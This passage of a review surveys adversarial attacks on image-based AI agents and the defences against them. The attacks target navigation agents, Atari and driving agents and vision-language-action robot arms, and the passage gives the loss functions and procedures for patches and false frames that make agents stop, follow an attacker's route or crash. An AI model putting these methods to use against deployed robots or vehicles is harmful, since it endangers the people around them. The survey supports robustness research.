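An agent searching for a television may need to recognise it in only one frame, because agents of this kind usually record what they find on a map. Suppose the television is in view for 50 frames and the detector has a 98% chance of missing it in each. If the misses were independent, the agent would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of spotting it at least once. With an 85% miss rate, the chance would be more than 99.9%. The true chances are lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster, but a search still gives the agent many opportunities.

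In Pong the odds favor the attacker, because one badly timed mistake loses a point. An attack that works on most frames will defeat a Pong agent but may only delay an agent searching a house. With the patch, the navigating agent reached the bed just as often but took longer routes, so its SPL fell from 56% to 46%.

Other explanations are specific to these experiments. A bed is large, and the agent may recognise it from a side that the patch doesn't cover. If a house has two chairs, a patch on one doesn't hide the other. The patches were also reproduced imperfectly, because Chen and colleagues designed them in one renderer, Mitsuba 3, and tested navigation in Habitat, which doesn't support transparent materials and so draws the patches more visibly.

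The navigation results come from fewer episodes than Chen and colleagues report. They describe 100 test episodes for each kind of object, but a success rate of 93.75% can't come from 100 episodes. It equals 15 out of 16, and the figure for beds fits 16 out of 17. If the totals were that small, the patch on the plant made the agent fail in five more episodes out of 16. The average drop of 22 percentage points is probably real, since five of the six targets became harder to find and none became easier, but the ranking of the targets could easily change in a larger test.

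These experiments used no printed patches. The attack also targets a detector, so its results provide little evidence about the PPO agents in *Consistent Attack*, whose networks map images directly to actions.

### Making an agent stop, or follow the wrong route

Some navigation agents receive an instruction in ordinary language, such as "walk past the sofa, turn left and stop at the top of the stairs". In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to make such an agent ignore its instruction once it reached a particular piece of furniture. Liu and colleagues' earlier attack targeted agents that answer questions about a house, and it corrupted their answers, not their routes.

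The attack targeted HAMT, an agent that combines the instruction, the current view and a memory of earlier views. HAMT navigates Matterport3D buildings along fixed points. At each point it sees a full panorama, then either moves to a neighbouring point or stops.

HAMT normally sees real photographs of these buildings, but the attack requires a differentiable renderer, so Yang and colleagues used simplified 3D scans. Even without an attack, the poorer images lowered the agent's success rate on R2R, a standard set of instructions, from 76% to 70%. All the comparisons below are between the same scan with and without an attack.

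The attacker chooses an object and a route v₁, v₂, … that the agent should follow from there. They then change the object's surface to reduce

L = −Σₜ log π(vₜ | instruction, earlier steps, views)

which is small when the agent finds each step of the attacker's route probable. The gradient runs back through the policy and the renderer to the object's texture. To keep the attack from depending on one particular instruction, the attacker trains it on several recorded routes that pass the object, each with its own instructions. The budget was 0.3 per colour value, or about 77 grey levels, so the change is easy to see. The attacker also needs the policy's parameters and a 3D model of the building.

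Each test used an instruction and a starting route that the researchers had not used to design the attack. They led the agent along the correct route to the object and then let it choose for itself. They ran 273 tests on R2R and 254 on RxR, which has longer instructions and routes.

| | R2R, no attack | R2R, attack | RxR, no attack | RxR, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops at the object (attack designed to stop it) | 1% | 76% | 14% | 25% |
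| Agent ends at the attacker's destination (attack designed to redirect it) | 4% | 22% | 6% | 20% |
| Agent ends at its proper destination (same redirecting attack) | 82% | 54% | 59% | 26% |

One repainted object could therefore make the agent stop in three quarters of the R2R tests. Sending the agent to a chosen place was much harder, because the attacker has to influence several decisions in a row, including some after the object has gone out of view. The redirecting attack still did a lot of harm when the agent didn't end up where the attacker wanted. On RxR, it more than halved the agent's success rate.

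Yang and colleagues think the stopping attack worked less well on RxR because the agent had learned to expect long routes. RxR routes average about 10.5 steps, and the attack had to stop the agent after four to six steps. The redirecting attack gives some support to this, because on RxR it raised the share of tests in which the agent passed through the attacker's destination from 35% to 79%, but the agent usually kept walking.

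In a follow-up experiment on R2R, the attack succeeded much more often when the attacker designed the object using several viewpoints. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 4% of tests when the attacker rendered only the first viewpoint, and in 19% with three viewpoints. Tripling the training time raised this to 27%. Increasing the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 had a smaller effect, from 16% to 22%.

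Yang and colleagues compared attacked objects only with untouched ones, so we don't know how a randomly repainted sofa would affect the agent. Random paint might well confuse the agent and account for part of the fall from 82% to 54%. It's much less likely to make the agent stop on the spot in 76% of tests, so the stopping attack is better evidence that an attacker can control the agent.

### Attacking without the network's parameters

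Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, attacked instruction-following agents without using gradients. Their attacker adds the same pattern to every frame of a walk. The attacker can see the probability the agent gives to each action and how far from its goal the agent ended up.

The pattern is Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that computer artists use for clouds and smoke. On a camera image it looks like haze or a dirty lens. A few numbers control its shape, so an attacker has far fewer possibilities to search than when choosing every pixel separately.

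The search is a genetic algorithm, like the one Qu and colleagues used to pick pixels on Atari screens. In each round, the attacker tries adding ten different textures to the current pattern and runs the whole walk with each. If a texture makes the agent leave its route, the attacker scores it by how much farther from the goal the agent ends and how much its SPL falls. If the agent keeps to the route, the score is

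R = Σₜ (probability of the likeliest wrong action − probability of the right action)

which is nearly the quantity Qu and colleagues used, added up over the walk. It tells the attacker whether the agent is getting less sure of itself, even if it hasn't made a mistake yet. The attacker adds the best texture to the pattern and breeds new textures from the two best. If no texture helps, the attacker switches from adding textures to subtracting them, or back again.

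The score for near misses mattered most. In a test on 165 instructions, a random search made HAMT fail on 23% of the instructions it normally completes. The failure rate was 31% when only the final outcome guided the search, 46% when only the action probabilities did, and 48% when both did.

Li and Jiang then tested HAMT on 2,349 R2R instructions in 11 buildings. They also attacked MapGPT on 165 instructions. MapGPT uses a general-purpose vision-language model to choose where to go next, and they tested it with two, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V. The table shows how often each attack made the agent fail an instruction that it completes without an attack.

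| Attack | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | 8% | 49% | 55% |
| Black rectangle | 39% | 18% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 19% | 59% | 77% |
| AdvNav | 50% | 66% | 87% |

Covering part of the view with a black rectangle was the second most effective attack on HAMT but the least effective on MapGPT. Changing the brightness of the whole image barely affected HAMT but succeeded against MapGPT about half the time. Both agents see the same buildings, so the images can't explain these differences.

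On HAMT, smooth noise did far more damage than Gaussian noise, which varies from pixel to pixel. This fits the idea that coarse patterns work better against networks trained on detailed images. Part of the difference comes from the search method, but smooth noise still reached 39% on the smaller set of instructions when Li and Jiang tuned it with the optimiser they had used for Gaussian noise. However, the paper gives no value for ε, its limit on the change to each pixel. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the smooth noise may simply have been stronger. It also means we can't compare any of these results with the Atari budgets.

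The attack also needs many trial runs. Li and Jiang tuned the pattern separately for each instruction, using up to 20 rounds of ten walks. The average was 6.8 rounds, or about 68 complete walks through the building before the actual attack. An attacker with a copy of the agent and a simulator could do this, but someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor couldn't. Li and Jiang did not test whether a pattern tuned for one instruction works on another. The fixed patterns for Atari games did work from one episode to the next.

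MapGPT may also fail by chance on an instruction it usually completes, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the attacker runs it up to 200 times and keeps whatever pattern was in place when it failed, some of those failures will be due to chance rather than the pattern.

MapGPT's performance does seem to have varied. With GPT-4V, AdvNav's 87.30% fits 55 failures out of 63 instructions, while the black rectangle's 27.40% fits 20 out of 73. No single total up to 165 fits both, so the number of instructions the agent completed without an attack must have changed between the two tests. Running each instruction 200 times on clean images would show how many of the failures happen without an attack.

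## What happens when the same attack is run on Atari, Doom and a driving simulator?

The agents lost most of their score in all three environments. Sun and colleagues ran their attack, SHIFT, on DQN agents in four Atari games, Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. When SHIFT replaced every frame, the average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34.1 to 1.2 in Freeway, from 75.4 to −354 in Doom and from 40.3 to 9.8 in AirSim.

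This comparison is limited evidence about realistic images, because every agent, including the driving agent, received 84 by 84 greyscale frames. SHIFT is also a semantic attack, so even a perfect driver might fail against it. We need other experiments to find out whether noise alone can mislead a driving agent.

### How SHIFT makes a false frame

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. In training, researchers add random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so it can be subtracted. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

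The network in SHIFT learns from recorded play to produce the next frame, given the last four frames and actions. For one training example in ten, Sun and colleagues hide this history, so the network also learns what frames look like in general. During an attack, SHIFT blends the two kinds of prediction:

noise = Γ · (prediction with the history) + (1 − Γ) · (prediction without it)

Γ rises from 0.3 in the first step to 0.8 in the last, which ties the picture more and more closely to recent events.

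Left alone, this process produces something close to the true next frame, which would do the agent little harm. The attacker therefore steers it with the victim's own Q-values. At each step, the attacker works out the finished image x̂ that the generator is heading for and the action π(x̂) that the victim would take on seeing it. They then adjust the unfinished image x:

x ← x − Γ₂ · ∇Q(s, π(x̂))

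Here s is the true situation, and Γ₂ sets how strongly the attacker alters the image. The formula rates the victim's action by its value in the true situation, not in the altered image. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian, and braking has a value of 5 while driving on has a value of −10. An image that makes the car brake scores 5 and one that makes it drive on scores −10, so the attacker aims for the second, for example by erasing the pedestrian.

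This steering can leave odd marks on the image. To reduce them, the attacker uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on real frames rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the attacker also adjusts the image to lower the rebuilding error.

The whole process takes five denoising steps and about 0.2 seconds per frame. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent that acts 15 times a second has only 0.07 seconds between actions. The attacker also needs access to the victim's network and the true state of the game at every moment, as well as full control of what the victim sees. They have to train a new diffusion model for each game, but the same model works against different agents playing that game.

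### True and imaginary histories

The attack has two versions, which differ only in the history they give the generator. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so each false frame stays close to what is happening. In Freeway, it adds a fake car, and the chicken slows down. In AirSim, it removes pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing but leaves the rest of the street unchanged.

SHIFT-I uses the frames that the victim has already seen, including the false ones, so the false frames form an imaginary episode that can drift far from the real one. In AirSim, the false frames show a car that has already passed the crossing, while the real car is still in front of it.

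Each version has a weakness that a defender could look for. With SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I produces frames that are consistent with each other, but a single true frame would reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning of a scene while staying consistent with both the earlier frames and the true frame.

### Attacking a quarter of the frames

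Sun and colleagues also limited SHIFT to a quarter of the frames. They chose frames by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, since a wrong action costs most when that gap is large. These are the scores of the undefended agents:

| | No attack | SHIFT-O, all frames | SHIFT-O, a quarter | SHIFT-I, all frames | SHIFT-I, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
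| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 | −318.0 | −326.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

With SHIFT-O applied to a quarter of the frames, the Pong agent still lost nearly every point, but the Doom agent kept most of its score. This difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the images. A Pong agent that misses the ball loses the point and can't win it back. The Doom scores look like those from a simple practice scenario in which the agent loses a point per time step until it shoots one monster. If so, an agent that sees unaltered frames three quarters of the time has plenty of chances to aim again.

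The AirSim agent lost about half its score. A collision is hard to undo, and the attack concentrates on the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. But the result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.

The "quarter" columns mean different things for the two versions. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame, while SHIFT-I continues its imaginary episode without steering it, so the agent never sees a true frame. In Freeway, steering the episode only some of the time did more harm than steering it constantly, both to the undefended agent and to two agents with diffusion-based defences. An agent that sees imaginary traffic can't avoid real cars, however the attacker chooses the frames. Showing it a recording of another game might do similar damage.

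The samples are also small. Sun and colleagues report ten runs per result, but five seems more likely. All 24 of their Freeway averages under attack in the main comparison are multiples of 0.2. An average of five whole-number scores is always a multiple of 0.2, while an average of ten is one only about half the time. Five runs are enough to establish the largest drops but not to rank attacks that scored within a few points of each other.

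### Training an agent to ignore small changes

Researchers developed most defences for image-based agents on Atari. Training on attacked images, the usual remedy for classifiers, didn't work well there. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a DQN agent trained with attacks on half its frames. It scored only 10.1 in Pong without an attack, and a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 still reduced its score to −21.

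Their own method, SA-DQN, is the DQN version of the SA-MDP defence. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each frame s:

penalty = max( Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*), −c )

Here a* is the agent's preferred action on the clean frame, and the altered frame s′ and rival action a are the worst combination within the budget. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 1.2 and "down" 1.0, but the worst allowed perturbation changes them to 1.05 and 1.10. The penalty is 0.05, the amount by which "down" now leads. Training lowers the penalty until "up" leads by the small margin c even on the worst altered frame. With a budget of 1/255, the resulting Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21.

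Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack can lower an agent's expected future reward by at most

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D

where R is the largest reward in one step and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an attack can cause. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is about 19,800 times D, although the expected reward can't fall by more than 200. A DQN agent always takes a single action, so D is either 0 or 1. For DQN, the theorem is therefore useful only when no allowed perturbation changes any action.

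Oikarinen and colleagues calculated that no perturbation of at most 1/255 could have changed any action SA-DQN took in their Pong tests. In RoadRunner, they could guarantee this for only 60% of its actions.

The protection doesn't extend far beyond the budget used in training. In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues found that SA-DQN kept its score of 21 at a budget of 0.01 but collapsed at 0.02. Oikarinen and colleagues got the same result with PGD, which had no effect at 3/255 (0.012) but lowered the score to −19.75 at 5/255 (0.020). Scores fell more gradually in Freeway, where Tekgul and colleagues recorded 30 without an attack, 29.4 to 30 at 0.02, and about 21 at 0.05.

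They also tested Visual Foresight, a defense that predicts the current frame from the last three and overrides the agent's action if the real and predicted frames lead to very different choices. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, it restored a perfect score against FGSM. Against fixed patterns, the agent scored 0.7 in one case and −21 in another. A fixed pattern is also present in the earlier frames, so the predicted frame may contain it too.

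### RADIAL and WocaR

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, pays more attention to how bad a wrong action would be. It computes a range for each Q-value that covers every perturbation within the budget. If the range of a worse action y overlaps the range of the preferred action a, an attacker might be able to make the agent switch. The training loss for each such pair is

loss = d · max( 0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + d/2 )

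where d is the gap between the two Q-values on the clean frame.

For example, suppose the Q-values are 1.2 for "up", 1.0 for "down" and 0.4 for "do nothing", and an attack can move each by up to 0.5. The loss for "down" is 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.18. The loss for "do nothing" is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.48. The range for "do nothing" overlaps less with the range for "up", but "do nothing" adds more to the loss because choosing it would reduce the expected reward more.

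The RADIAL and SA-DQN agents for Pong both trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255. At 5/255, where SA-DQN had failed, the RADIAL agent kept its score of 21. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on Procgen, whose levels vary between episodes. The table compares ordinary PPO agents with RADIAL agents, without an attack and under PGD at 5/255. The "full range" consists mostly of levels the agents hadn't trained on.

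| Game and levels | PPO, no attack | PPO, PGD | RADIAL, no attack | RADIAL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, training levels | 30.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| FruitBot, full range | 26.1 | 8.5 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun, training levels | 8.3 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| CoinRun, full range | 6.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper, training levels | 8.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Jumper, full range | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

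The defence worked on new levels as well as the training levels. It reduced performance in normal play, but mostly on the training levels. This is encouraging for agents in varied surroundings, though results from Procgen's cartoon graphics are weak evidence about street scenes.

SA-DQN and RADIAL both look at one decision at a time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, point out that some plans are dangerous even if each decision is fairly stable. A robot can walk home past a bomb or take a route well away from it, and a single wrong step matters much more on the first route. Their method, WocaR, trains a second network to estimate the future reward under the worst possible attack. The target for that estimate is

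reward now + γ · (lowest worst-case value among the actions an attacker could cause next)

The agent then learns to prefer actions that score well on both this estimate and the usual one. WocaR also penalises instability more heavily in frames where the choice of action matters most.

Liang and colleagues tested the SA-DQN and WocaR agents against PA-AD, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to decide how best to mislead the victim. In BankHeist, with an attack budget of 3/255, PA-AD cut the SA-DQN agent's score from 1,245 to 489, while PGD with the same budget cut it only to 1,176. PA-AD cut the WocaR agent's score from 1,220 to 754. A defence that works well against PGD may therefore still fail against a better attack of the same size.

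### Cleaning the picture first

Diffusion models can also protect an agent. DMBP uses one to reconstruct the true frame from the attacked frame and the recent history, then passes the reconstruction to the agent. DP-DQN uses one to produce several estimates of the true situation, and its policy allows for the worst of them.

Sun and colleagues tested both, along with SA-DQN, WocaR and a similar training method called CAR-DQN. They did not test RADIAL. Here SHIFT replaced every frame:

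| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Doom, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.2 | −354 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | −375 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | −300 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | −335 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | −116 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | −185 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

All five defences helped against SHIFT-O in Freeway. In AirSim, the agents with SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN did worse under attack than the agent with no defence. The extra training may have made these three agents worse drivers even when they aren't attacked. The paper doesn't give their scores without an attack, so the result doesn't establish that Atari defences backfire on realistic scenes. In Jumper, for comparison, RADIAL training lowered the normal score on familiar levels by about a quarter.

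The diffusion-based defences kept about half of the normal AirSim score under SHIFT-O but did not help against SHIFT-I. DMBP uses the recent history to infer what the current frame should show, and SHIFT-I falsifies that history as well as the current frame.

Attacking fewer frames again made a large difference. With DMBP, the Doom agent scored 65.2 when SHIFT-O attacked half the frames and −184.8 when it attacked all of them. The AirSim agent's score had already fallen to 28.1 when the attack changed only 15% of frames.

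### Do small perturbations understate the danger?

Sun and colleagues argue that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget can barely change what a picture means, and that this limitation makes existing defences look better than they are. The first claim follows mostly from arithmetic. If a pedestrian is 51 grey levels darker than the road, an attacker with a budget of 15 can lighten the pedestrian and darken the road by 15 levels each, which leaves a contrast of 21. A ball on a plain Atari screen often has even more contrast with its background.

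For the second part, the main evidence is a comparison in Freeway against the DP-DQN agent:

| Attack | Score | Frames on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Both versions of SHIFT harmed the agent much more than PGD did. The rotation changed the agent's action slightly more often than SHIFT-O did but lowered its score less, probably because SHIFT-O steers the agent towards actions that are bad in the true situation.

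SHIFT-O has no advantage over PGD against an agent with no defence. In Freeway tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD at 1/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score to 0, while SHIFT-O reduced it to 1.2. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a PPO agent in Pong, where both attacks took the undefended agent to −21. With DMBP in place, the agent scored 20.8 under PGD at 1/255 and −12.3 under SHIFT-O. Testing only small perturbations therefore understates the danger to a defended agent, but such perturbations can make an undefended agent fail completely without changing what the picture means.

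An attack can beat a defended agent without changing the meaning of the picture. When Sun and colleagues shifted the Pong picture by one pixel, the SA-DQN agent lost 21–0, although the ball and paddles kept their positions relative to each other. The DMBP agent still won, with a score of 17.8. A one-pixel shift can change individual pixel values by far more than the small amounts SA-DQN is trained to withstand.

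The comparison may also slightly understate PGD's strength. The table appears to use the standard version, which isn't adapted to get past a denoiser. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study that used more advanced attacks to break 13 published defences for image classifiers, so a PGD attack designed for DP-DQN might do better than 29.0.

It's also unclear how much of SHIFT's own success comes from changing the meaning of the frames. In Freeway, SHIFT-O frames were slightly more similar to the originals than PGD frames with a budget of one grey level (0.9990 against 0.9972 on a standard measure where 1 means identical). SHIFT may have changed one small car and nothing else, or its steering may have added a faint pattern that fooled the network in the usual way. Its success against denoisers favours the first explanation, since a denoiser should remove a faint pattern. A more direct test would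 be to ask people what they would do if they saw the false frames.

Neither the main comparison nor the appendix includes PGD scores for Doom or AirSim. For those two environments, there are only example pictures. The experiments therefore don't show whether PGD would make the AirSim agent crash.

### Ordinary noise on a racetrack

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked DQN agents in Pong, the Atari racing game Enduro and the 3D racing simulator TORCS. All three agents used the same network design. The scores cover only the first 500 frames, so the Pong agent has just 6 points without an attack.

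| Game | Budget | No attack | White-box FGSM | FGSM from a substitute | Gradients estimated from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| TORCS | 0.1 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 14.9 |

FGSM cut the TORCS agent's reward by 99%, to 5.8, which is about what the car normally earns in five frames. So the method that works on Atari also works on a simple 3D driving view, without removing anything from the scene.

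The perturbation budget for TORCS, however, was 0.05, ten times the 0.005 used for the Atari games. Pan and colleagues report no TORCS scores at 0.005, so we can't tell whether a weaker attack would also have worked. At 0.05, each pixel can change by about 13 grey levels, which a person might well notice.

The pattern of the change mattered, not just its size. A random pattern with a budget of 0.05 or 0.1 left the TORCS score slightly above normal, while a fixed pattern made by averaging the gradients from just ten frames reduced it to about 8.6. Racetrack frames are apparently similar enough for averaging to work, though in principle it should work less well when frames vary more.

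The pattern's effect also depended on which frames it was made from. Pan and colleagues took the first 60 frames and made one pattern from the 12 whose Q-values differed most between actions, and another from the 12 whose Q-values differed least. At 0.05, the first pattern cut the score to 30 and the second only to 303.

The last column of the table is for an attacker who can query the policy but doesn't know its parameters. To estimate each pixel's slope, the attacker makes that pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the outputs. An 84 by 84 frame needs 2 × 7,056 = 14,112 queries. Pan and colleagues reduced this to about 3,500 by testing random pixels and then exploring the neighbours of those with steep slopes. With this shortcut, the score at 0.05 was 43, almost the same as for FGSM from a substitute. This kind of attack needs many more queries with a better camera,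 and the full method would take about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Patterns placed in the scene

All of these attacks require access to the image after the camera or simulator has produced it. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, instead put a patterned rectangle beside a virtual racetrack. They wanted the pattern to steer a car to a place they chose, such as off the road to the right.

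To design the pattern, they first trained a network to predict the next view from the current view and the car's action. Their method then works as follows:

1. The attacker draws the rectangle into the current view, adjusting its position and angle to match the car's movement.
2. The victim's policy chooses an action.
3. The prediction network estimates the next view, and the attacker measures how far it is from a picture of the car in the target position.
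4. After 25 time steps, the attacker adds up these differences and traces the gradient back to the pattern.
5. The attacker adjusts the pattern and repeats the drive, up to 1,000 times.

In three test drives, the pattern reduced the reward over those 25 steps by 18% on a straight road and by 32% on both a left turn and a right turn. Random patterns reduced it by 11% on the right turn and by 0% on the other two drives. On the straight road, the car ended up partly off the track, although the target picture showed it completely off.

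The attack needs a conspicuous pattern. Buddareddygari and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.9, almost the full range from black to white. On the straight road, a pattern limited to changes of 0.1 disturbed the car's actions no more than a random one had. Moving the rectangle partly out of view also weakened the attack.

The simulator, CarRacing, shows the car from directly above in simple greyscale graphics. In that view, the rectangle never disappears behind another object or shrinks into the distance. The experiment shows that a fixed object can steer an agent over many decisions, but doing the same with a roadside sign seen through a windscreen would be harder.

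Pan and colleagues tested a printed pattern with a real camera on a small toy robot called Anki Vector. They trained a DQN policy to drive the robot around a closed playground, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for hitting anything. The attack aimed to make the robot take the action that its network rated worst.

A printed pattern looks different from the file on the attacker's computer because printers and cameras alter colours and nobody can position the paper perfectly. Pan and colleagues therefore designed the pattern to work under random changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, and with only part of it showing. They tested it from 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side.

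With the pattern directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 55% of the time using the network's actual gradients and 50% using gradients estimated from queries. In the other four positions, the rates were 33% to 48% with actual gradients and 29% to 38% with estimated ones. The robot has only three actions (forward, left and right), so it might sometimes have chosen the attacker's action anyway. Testing a blank sheet of paper in the same positions would have shown how often, but the results include no such control.

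## Are robots that run on vision-language-action models vulnerable?

The models that researchers have attacked are vulnerable, both in simulation and on real robot arms. In several simulated experiments, a patch covering about 5% of the camera image made the robot fail every attempt. It's less clear how many of these failures any large, odd object in view would also have caused. None of the experiments tested the commercial systems that companies are now trying out in factories.

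### From a picture to a motor command

OpenVLA, the most frequently attacked VLA, controls a robot arm as follows:

1. A camera takes a picture, and two image encoders turn it into visual tokens. Each token is a list of numbers describing one small square of the picture.
2. A language model receives these tokens together with a written instruction, such as "pick up the can".
3. The language model produces seven output tokens, much as a chatbot produces words. Three say how far the gripper should move along each axis, three say how far it should rotate, and the last opens or closes it.
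4. A simple conversion turns each token into a motor command.
5. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

Vision-language-action models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, whereas Atari agents learn from rewards. This difference matters little to an attacker who has the model's parameters, because they can still compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels.

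Robot policies have improved a lot since OpenVLA appeared in 2024. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable VLA. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that DeepMind evaluated the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows and pipetting liquids. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot using the model picked out and sorted car parts with 96% success, though DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. Only DeepMind's robotics partners have access to the model. DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to deceptive written requests, not altered images.

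The attack studies all use research models that outsiders can run, such as OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attacks the newest of these, including "world action models", which are robot policies that also predict how the scene will change. These results don't prove that Gemini Robotics 2.5 has the same weakness, but a model that performs well in normal work can still fail under attack. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an improved version of OpenVLA completed 91% of long tasks normally and 9% with an adversarial patch in view.

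### Making the arm move the wrong way

An ordinary attack makes the correct output less probable, but OpenVLA's easiest wrong output may be just one step away on its 256-step scale, which changes the command by only about 0.007. Wang and colleagues began their 2024 study of OpenVLA with this problem, which Atari attackers don't have.

Their main attack therefore pushes each command towards whichever end of its range is farthest from the correct value. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives to step k, and yₖ is the value of that step, the attack minimises

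( Σₖ pₖ yₖ − y_far )²

The sum is the average command, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a command can range from 0 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, so the end of the range farthest from it is 1. If the model gives 0.3 a probability of 80% and 0.9 a probability of 20%, the average is 0.42 and the loss is 0.34. A patch that makes the two equally likely raises the average to 0.60 and lowers the loss to 0.16. Moving probability from 0.3 to a neighbouring step would barely change the loss, so the attacker would gain little from it.

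Wang and colleagues also designed patches that send the gripper in the wrong direction and others that force chosen commands to a fixed value, such as zero. They pasted each patch into the camera image where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. The table shows average failure rates over four LIBERO suites of 500 episodes each, for attacks on the three commands that move the gripper through space.

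| Patch | Designed in simulation | Designed from real robot video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Correct token made less probable | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Largest error | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Movement forced to zero | 100% | 86.6% |

A random patch in the same place did little harm, so the patch's pattern caused most of the failures. When the researchers designed the patch in simulation, the ordinary attack did almost as well as the largest-error attack, despite the problem of neighbouring steps. The new loss made a clear difference only with real video.

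Forcing any one of the three movement commands to zero made over 99% of attempts fail. Doing the same to one of the rotation commands made 68% fail, probably because many tasks can be done without that rotation.

### Does a patch made from real video work in simulation?

The right-hand column of the table suggests that a patch can carry over from real images to rendered ones. But Wang and colleagues designed those BridgeData V2 patches on the general version of OpenVLA and tested them on versions tuned for LIBERO. These versions share most of what they learned, so the result doesn't show that a patch can transfer to an unrelated network.

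A later attempt to repeat the result mostly failed. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed largest-error patches from the same collection of real video and tested them on OpenVLA in the same four suites. The average failure rate rose from about 26% without a patch to 36%, far below 100%. When they designed the same kind of patch in simulation, 92% to 100% of task attempts failed, in line with the original study. Patch placement or details of the optimisation might explain why the real-video results differ, but nobody has tested this.

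Fu and colleagues' own method did work with real video, and its patch made OpenVLA fail more than 99% of its attempts in every suite. So a patch can carry over from real to rendered images, but it's doubtful that the original attack does this reliably.

### Designing a patch from the first few frames

An attacker may not be able to watch a robot complete its task before designing a patch. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task that can last 220 to 520 steps, then adds one fixed patch for the rest of the task.

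The attacker finds the part of the image that the model weights most heavily when processing the instruction, and puts the patch there. The patch is meant to shift the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names and to steer the arm off its path. To choose the direction, the attacker tries 100 possible directions of movement and picks the one that would bend the path most sharply.

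The attack made 59% of attempts fail on average when it had ten frames to learn from, and 81% when it had 30. The largest-error attack made 59% fail with 30 frames. These rates probably cover only tasks that the robot completes without a patch, because the largest-error attack with ten frames made 12% of LIBERO-Long attempts fail, while OpenVLA normally fails about 46% of them.

Compressing or blurring the picture barely helped, lowering the failure rate from 81% to 79% and 80% respectively. These defences remove fine detail, but a patch with no limit on its colours can rely on coarse shapes. The attacker needs the model's attention maps and enough access to optimise the patch, so they can't mount this attack just by watching the robot.

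### From simulation to a real arm

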